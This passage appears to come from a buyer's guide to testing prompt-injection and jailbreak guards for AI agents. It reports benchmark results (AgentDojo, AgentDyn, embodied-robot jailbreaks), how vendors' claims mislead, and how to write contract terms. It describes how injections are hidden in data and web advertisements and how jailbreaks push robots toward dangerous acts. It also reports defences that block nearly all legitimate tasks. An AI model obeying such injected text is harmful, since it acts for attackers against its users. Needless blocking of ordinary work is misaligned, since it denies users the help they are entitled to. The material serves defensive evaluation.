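| ROPE | 59.6% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on all five agents tested, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. ProtectAI also had the weakness on vague requests described earlier for PIGuard. With such requests, the agent looks for instructions in what it reads, so an attacker can make an injection look like ordinary data.

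Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request on the three agents in the main comparison. Ma and colleagues explain that for many open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, so no wording could get a payment through. But on a fourth agent, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five of 24 attacks on open-ended tasks got past Progent.

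The loss of clean utility (the share of tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack) varied more than the protection did. DRIFT reduced clean utility by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but not at all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points, or four of the 57 tasks, on these three agents. Several of the researchers who ran this test also developed ROPE, so a buyer should look for an independent test of it.

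### When the plan has to change

Progent's small loss of usefulness on AgentDojo may be due more to the tasks than to Progent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of 97 AgentDojo tasks required the agent to change its plan in response to what it found, so a defence that holds the agent to its original plan loses little. Few of the tasks contain helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence can also ignore all such instructions without losing much.

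AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as the tasks in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases. These are some of the results with GPT-4o.

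| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL and Progent would both look excellent if the test measured only attack success, because that measure ignores the useful work they blocked. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it turns the request into a fixed program at the start and can't handle a login page that the request didn't mention. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

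Prompt Guard 2 shows why a test should measure utility under attack separately. It did no harm when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use such a guard to stop an agent from working.

Li and colleagues concluded that nearly all defences were far from ready for real use. Their lead researcher had helped build both PIGuard and DRIFT, and so had no obvious motive to make those two look bad. Two newer systems have since done better. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, ROPE kept 43.3% clean utility on GPT-4o-mini, against 46.7% with no defence, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut clean utility from 36.7% to 25.0%. Zheng and colleagues' StepGuard is a small model that judges each action. On a different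 agent, it held attack success to 9.3% with 66.7% utility, but they didn't test it against adaptive attackers.

### Robots in a simulated home

False blocks also determine how useful a guarded robot is. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested six guards on a simulated household robot with GPT-4o planning its actions. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, such as requests that would start a fire, and disguised the dangerous ones with five kinds of jailbreak. Here the user is the attacker, so checking whether an action matches the user's request would not help.

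The "predicted" column is the unguarded robot's completion rate multiplied by the share of safe instructions that the guard didn't block. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard figures are for versions that read the robot's plan without camera images.

| Guard | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed, predicted | Safe tasks completed, measured | Attacks that caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
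| None | – | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard | 31.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

Robots completed roughly fewer tasks as the rate of false blocks rose. RoboSafe allowed more completions than its false-block rate would predict, possibly because it can propose a safer action after a block, but it still made the robot nearly useless. RoboSafe relies on a language model to write its safety conditions, which were far too sensitive, while AgentSpec applies fixed rules. The timing of the check doesn't explain the difference in their results, because both systems check each action just before the robot performs it.

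AgentSpec's guard pass rate was 80%, but only 36% of attacks ended in the intended harm. For tasks that specified a final state, Wang and colleagues checked the state of the objects in the simulator. For the others, GPT-4o judged the outcome from the robot's actions, which is less reliable.

### Wrong rules, simulated tools and tired approvers

A system can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow a harmful action if the rules are wrong. If the shop's rules treat every file in its invoice folder as trusted, a forged invoice in that folder will pass an origin check. Rules also take work to write, and Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. The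 buyer should test the rules that will run in the product, including on requests that nobody had in mind when writing them.

Simulated tools are simpler than real ones. AgentDojo represents a website as plain text and puts the injection in the site owner's own text, whereas AgentDyn uses realistic page code and puts the injection in an advertisement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even AgentDyn can't capture the variety of real environments, and that its attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because many agents stopped to ask and left the task unfinished. A product that asks for confirmation may be safer and slower than these results suggest.

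People get tired of approving each of an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the judge in the agent's auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the judge, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions is still hard to dismiss. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

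Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. An operator can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and describe each action by its effect, because "Pay £180 to an account you have never used" is easier to judge than a line of code. The operator can test the approvers as Anthropic did, by adding harmless imitations of forbidden actions to the queue and counting how many they reject.

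## How do the measurements become a buying decision?

After testing several guards, a buyer knows each one's recall and false-block rate on each channel, the delay it adds, and perhaps the cost of extra hardware. One guard is rarely best on all of these measures, so a buyer may want to combine them into a single score and choose the guard that scores highest.

### Why a single score misleads

Wang and colleagues ranked 13 guard configurations by averaging five measures: attack success rate, guard pass rate, added delay, extra graphics memory, and the false-block rate on hard benign prompts. Before averaging, they rescaled each measure so that the best guard in the comparison scored 1 and the worst scored 0. Prompt Guard came first with 0.83, although it let through about 60% of attacks. Because it is so small, it scored 0.99 for delay and 1.00 for memory, which made up for its 0.44 on guard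 pass rate.

Changing the weights changes the winner. This table recalculates the ranking from the published scores, giving equal weight to the measures listed.

| Measures in the average | Winner | Prompt Guard's place |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Prompt Guard | 1st |
| All except memory | WildGuard (output) | 4th |
| Attack success, guard pass rate, false blocks | GuardReasoner (output) | 7th |
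| Attack success only | GuardReasoner (input) | 8th |

A company with idle graphics cards has no reason to care about memory, and for that company the original ranking is simply wrong.

Another problem is that the rescaling makes each guard's score depend on which other guards are in the comparison. Llama Guard, used as an output guard, came second, but it would have come fourth with the same results if SmoothLLM, which had by far the highest attack success rate, had been left out. Llama Guard hardly deserved second place, since it lowered the attack success rate only from 23.7% to 22.5%. By the same calculation, having no guard would score about 0.68 and beat seven of the 13 guards.

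Wang and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the buyer's circumstances. Averaging the measures lets a good result on one offset a failure on another, but for a shop, saving memory doesn't make up for leaking a customer's address.

### Limits first, then recall

A better method starts with requirements that every guard must meet, however good it is in other ways. The buyer should write them down before seeing any results, because a limit is easy to relax later for a guard somebody already likes.

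Suppose the kettle shop sets three requirements. The guard may block at most 0.5% of ordinary messages in the shop's own traffic, a limit the shop chose using the cost rule. It may add at most 400 ms of latency at the 95th percentile. It must also have a measured recall for injections in every channel the shop accepts, so an empty cell in the coverage table counts as a failure.

The shop tries three guards, all invented for this example. It sets each guard's threshold to block about 0.5% of a tuning sample, then runs the guards on fresh messages.

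| | Limit | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-block rate, shop's traffic | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 95th-percentile added delay | 400 ms | 40 ms | 220 ms | 350 ms |
| Recall, typed messages | Must have a result | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Recall, reviews and e-mails | Must have a result | 90% | 84% | 81% |
| Recall, text in photos | Must have a result | untested | 80% | 78% |

Alder is the fastest and has the highest recall in both channels where it has a result, so it would rank first on almost any average. The shop rejects it because attackers can send photos, which Alder can't read.

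Birch and Cedar meet all the limits, so the shop ranks them by recall in their weakest channel. Birch leads 80% to 78%. With ten candidates, the shop would use this ranking to choose two or three for an adaptive test, which takes too much skilled work to run on every guard.

In the adaptive test, a skilled tester has six attempts to make each of 40 different attacks work. With no guard, 31 attacks succeed, compared with 22 with Birch and nine with Cedar. By McNemar's test, the gap between Birch and Cedar is unlikely to be due to chance, however much their failures overlap. The shop buys Cedar, although it is slower and had slightly lower recall on the fixed attacks.

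The no-guard result matters even when only one guard is left. If Birch were the only finalist, the shop would be paying to cut successful attacks from 31 with no guard to 22, and might get more from spending that money on restricting what its assistant can do.

Fixed limits can also reject a good guard by chance. A guard that wrongly blocks 18 of 3,000 messages has a measured rate of 0.6%, but its true rate could be from about 0.4% to 0.9%. If a guard narrowly misses a limit, the shop should test it on more messages before dropping it. If every guard clearly fails, the shop has to relax a limit, close a channel or give the assistant less power. Ranking the guards by average score would have hidden that they all failed, because one guard always ranks first.

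### A fair trial

Every guard should receive the same prompts, and the buyer should choose every threshold by the same rule. Vendors may use the tuning sample to adjust their products, but none should see the test prompts. The buyer should offer every vendor the same amount of help. If one vendor's engineers spend a week on the installation and the buyer's staff install a rival product alone, the difference in results will partly reflect the engineers' work.

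SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a testing laboratory's plan for comparing commercial guards, avoids this by using each vendor's recommended default settings. Many companies install security products this way, but differences between the defaults then affect the results. A buyer who can adjust the thresholds should do so.

Two of the laboratory's other precautions are worth copying. It gives each vendor a separate test environment, so that one product's tests can't affect another's. It also runs a few simple attacks first, to check that the guard is receiving the inputs, retrieved documents and outputs. Without that check, an installation mistake can look like poor recall.

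Free software can do much of the repetitive work. Red Hat used a program called EvalHub to test the text-pattern guard described earlier, then ran a small classifier on the same prompts.

| | Text patterns | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| False-block rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| 95th-percentile delay | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat describes the classifier as about three times slower, which is true of the median, but it was 14 times slower at the 95th percentile. A buyer with a delay limit needs the 95th percentile figure. EvalHub also accepts a buyer's own labelled prompts.

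A test like this measures only the guard's verdicts. Buyers should also test each finalist within their whole system, including their model, instructions and tools, and run the same attacks on that system without a guard.

Before blocking anything, the shop should run the chosen guard in shadow mode on live traffic, long enough to include the busiest day of the week. It should agree the data-handling terms first, because a hosted guard will receive real customers' messages. The shadow run gives the best estimate of the false-block rate, but it can't show how customers react to a block or whether an agent can still finish its task. The shop can find that out by turning on blocking for a small share of customers first.

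### Reading a vendor's claims

Vendors' own results are no substitute for a trial, but they help a buyer decide which guards to try. NeuralTrust, a company that sells guards, published unusually detailed results from tests in July 2026. It reports that "at matched false-positive rates" its jailbreak guard leads AWS's by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's by 59. These are the figures behind that claim:

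| | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 33.0% | 0.0% |

The two guards have very different false-block rates. At the large shop with a million requests a day, NeuralTrust's guard would stop about 180 more attacks a day than AWS's, but it would also turn away about 23,000 legitimate requests, compared with fewer than 500 for AWS's. By the cost rule, NeuralTrust's guard is the better choice only if a missed attack is at least 125 times as harmful as a false block.

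NeuralTrust couldn't have raised the false-block rate of AWS's product to 2.3%, because that product was already at its most sensitive setting. NeuralTrust could have set its own guard to block less readily, but the lowest false-block rate among the guard's three published settings was 2.1%.

A buyer should also ask who wrote the attacks. NeuralTrust built this test around its own attack categories and acknowledges that this favors its guard. Its guard for indirect injection has a higher recall, 99.8%, but the test cases came from the same collection as the training data. About 94% of the attacks came from two sources, on which the guard scored 100%. On web pages prepared for browser agents, it caught 81% of only 53 attacks.

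Overall figures may also be wrong for a particular buyer. NeuralTrust's jailbreak guard wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless prompts overall, but 0.6% of those written for airlines and 5.7% of those written for energy companies. An energy company that relied on the overall figure might get more than twice as many false blocks as it expected.

Each result also describes only the version tested. NeuralTrust regularly retrains its guards on new examples of the kinds of mistakes they make in customers' traffic, so the July figures may not describe the guard it sells in December. The company says a new version must beat the old one on its benchmark before release, but a version can improve on that benchmark and still get worse on a buyer's traffic.

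Buyers should check whether the publisher of a comparison sells one of the products in it, as NeuralTrust does. Sponsorship is a weaker link but still worth knowing about. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes widely used security guidance, names three AI security vendors, Lakera, Prompt Security and Calypso AI, among its former sponsors. Larger security companies have since bought all three, so results from before a takeover may describe a product that the new owner has changed or renamed.

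Independent laboratories have a better claim to neutrality. SecureIQLab funds its own test and doesn't let vendors withdraw just because they scored badly. However, vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, which gives the laboratory some reason to keep them happy. Its test plan lists 18 products under consideration, including products from Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Eight of the 32 test scenarios measure false blocks, for example of 16-digit numbers that aren't card numbers. The plan excludes firewalls made only for agents.

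The laboratory scores security and ease of operation separately, but its security score combines blocking with logging. A guard earns 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and nothing otherwise. A guard that logs every attack and blocks none would score 25%, the same as one that blocks and logs a quarter of attacks and misses the rest. A buyer should ask how many attacks the guard blocked.

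Academic researchers have no product to sell, but many of their studies leave out commercial services. Young, for example, tested only guards that anyone can download. One reason for such gaps is probably that a hosted service's terms may forbid attacks on it, even for research. The same terms can apply to a buyer, who should get written permission before starting a trial.

### What standards groups ask for

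The most useful official text for a buyer is the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The standard contains 191 testable requirements, and OWASP recommends it for assessing vendors. Each requirement has a level from 1 (for every AI system) to 3 (for systems that face sophisticated attackers). OWASP advises most systems in live use to aim for at least level 2.

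The two chapters that apply directly to guards are *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* and *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. This table summarises some of their requirements, as worded in an early 2026 edition, and what each one leaves to the buyer.

| Requirement | Level | What the buyer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Run a version-controlled set of attack tests on every model update | 1 | Which attacks, and what result counts as a failure |
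| Measure and document the false-positive rate of detectors that check outside data | 2 | The highest acceptable rate |
| Measure missed attacks separately for subgroups, such as styles of language | 2 | Which subgroups, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Make sure injected text can't override the review of an agent's risky actions | 2 | How many attacks to try, and of what kind |
| Test detectors with adaptive attacks designed to evade them | 3 | The attacker's knowledge, feedback and number of attempts |

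These are the right things to measure, but neither chapter sets a numerical limit. A vendor whose detector flags 10% of harmless documents could meet the second requirement by writing that figure down. The chapters also don't set a minimum number of test cases, so a vendor could satisfy them with a very small test.

A more serious weakness is that adaptive tests are required only at level 3. A company that follows OWASP's advice and stops at level 2 could meet every requirement in the table's first four rows without anyone revising an attack to get past the guard. Adaptive attacks often defeat guards that do well against fixed ones, so a buyer should ask for adaptive tests at level 2 as well.

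In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constant attempts to find new attacks, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof rules out any vendor's claim of complete protection, but it can't help a buyer choose between two guardrail systems because it doesn't measure how hard the successful prompts are to find.

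A buyer without the skills for adaptive testing can hire someone to do it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) lists good and bad signs in companies that sell such tests, and warns against superficial tests that try only jailbreaks. The criteria cover only the testers, so the buyer still needs separate requirements for the guard.

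### Contract terms that keep the results valid

A trial measures one version of a guard in front of one model. OWASP warns that hosted models may change their behaviour without notice, and the same can happen to a hosted guard. The contract should therefore include:

- permission to attack the product during the trial and for as long as the contract lasts, including through an outside tester
- notice before any change to the guard, including a change to a language model it relies on
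- the right to stay on the tested version (a "pinned" version) while the buyer tests the new one
- access to risk scores and control over thresholds, because a guard that returns only allow or block can't be set to a chosen false-block rate
- a log of every verdict, with the score, the threshold and the exact version of the guard
- limits on where the vendor processes messages, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them, with the same limits for test prompts
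- the right to leave without penalty if a new version fails the limits that the buyer set for the trial

Vendors may resist pinned versions with some justification, because an old version stays vulnerable to attacks that the new one blocks, and running many versions at once is expensive. A reasonable compromise is to pin each version for a fixed period, such as 30 days, with an exception for urgent security fixes, which the buyer can test as soon as they go live. Small customers may have little power to negotiate such terms. They may benefit from a guard they can download and run themselves, because it changes only when they replace it.

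OWASP's chapter on model changes has useful wording for some of these terms. It calls for logging the exact model identifier the provider returns, or recording that none was supplied. At level 2, a change by the provider should trigger a new security evaluation before the model is used further in high-risk work. At level 3, if the provider reveals too little about its versions, the system should stop or wait for explicit approval. The chapter also calls for gradual rollouts that reverse automatically when errors, delays or guardrail alerts pass an agreed limit.

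A fixed assessment schedule is less useful for guards, which may change many times in a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, but a vendor may not consider a change significant even if it doubles one customer's false blocks.

The buyer should retest after every update to the guard or to the protected model, which is practical if most of the test runs automatically. The buyer needs to rerun and revise the attacks that succeeded before, test a new sample of ordinary messages, and apply the original limits on false blocks and delay. McNemar's test can show whether the new version is worse. A full adaptive test can wait for larger updates.

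A vendor may forget to tell the buyer that it has changed the guard. To detect such changes, the buyer can send the guard the same 200 messages every day, all with scores close to the threshold, and record the results. If the guard is a language model used as a judge, its scores will vary a little from day to day, so only a lasting shift in the average suggests a change. A small classifier normally gives the same message the same score each time, so if its scores change overnight, the vendor has probably changed the guard.
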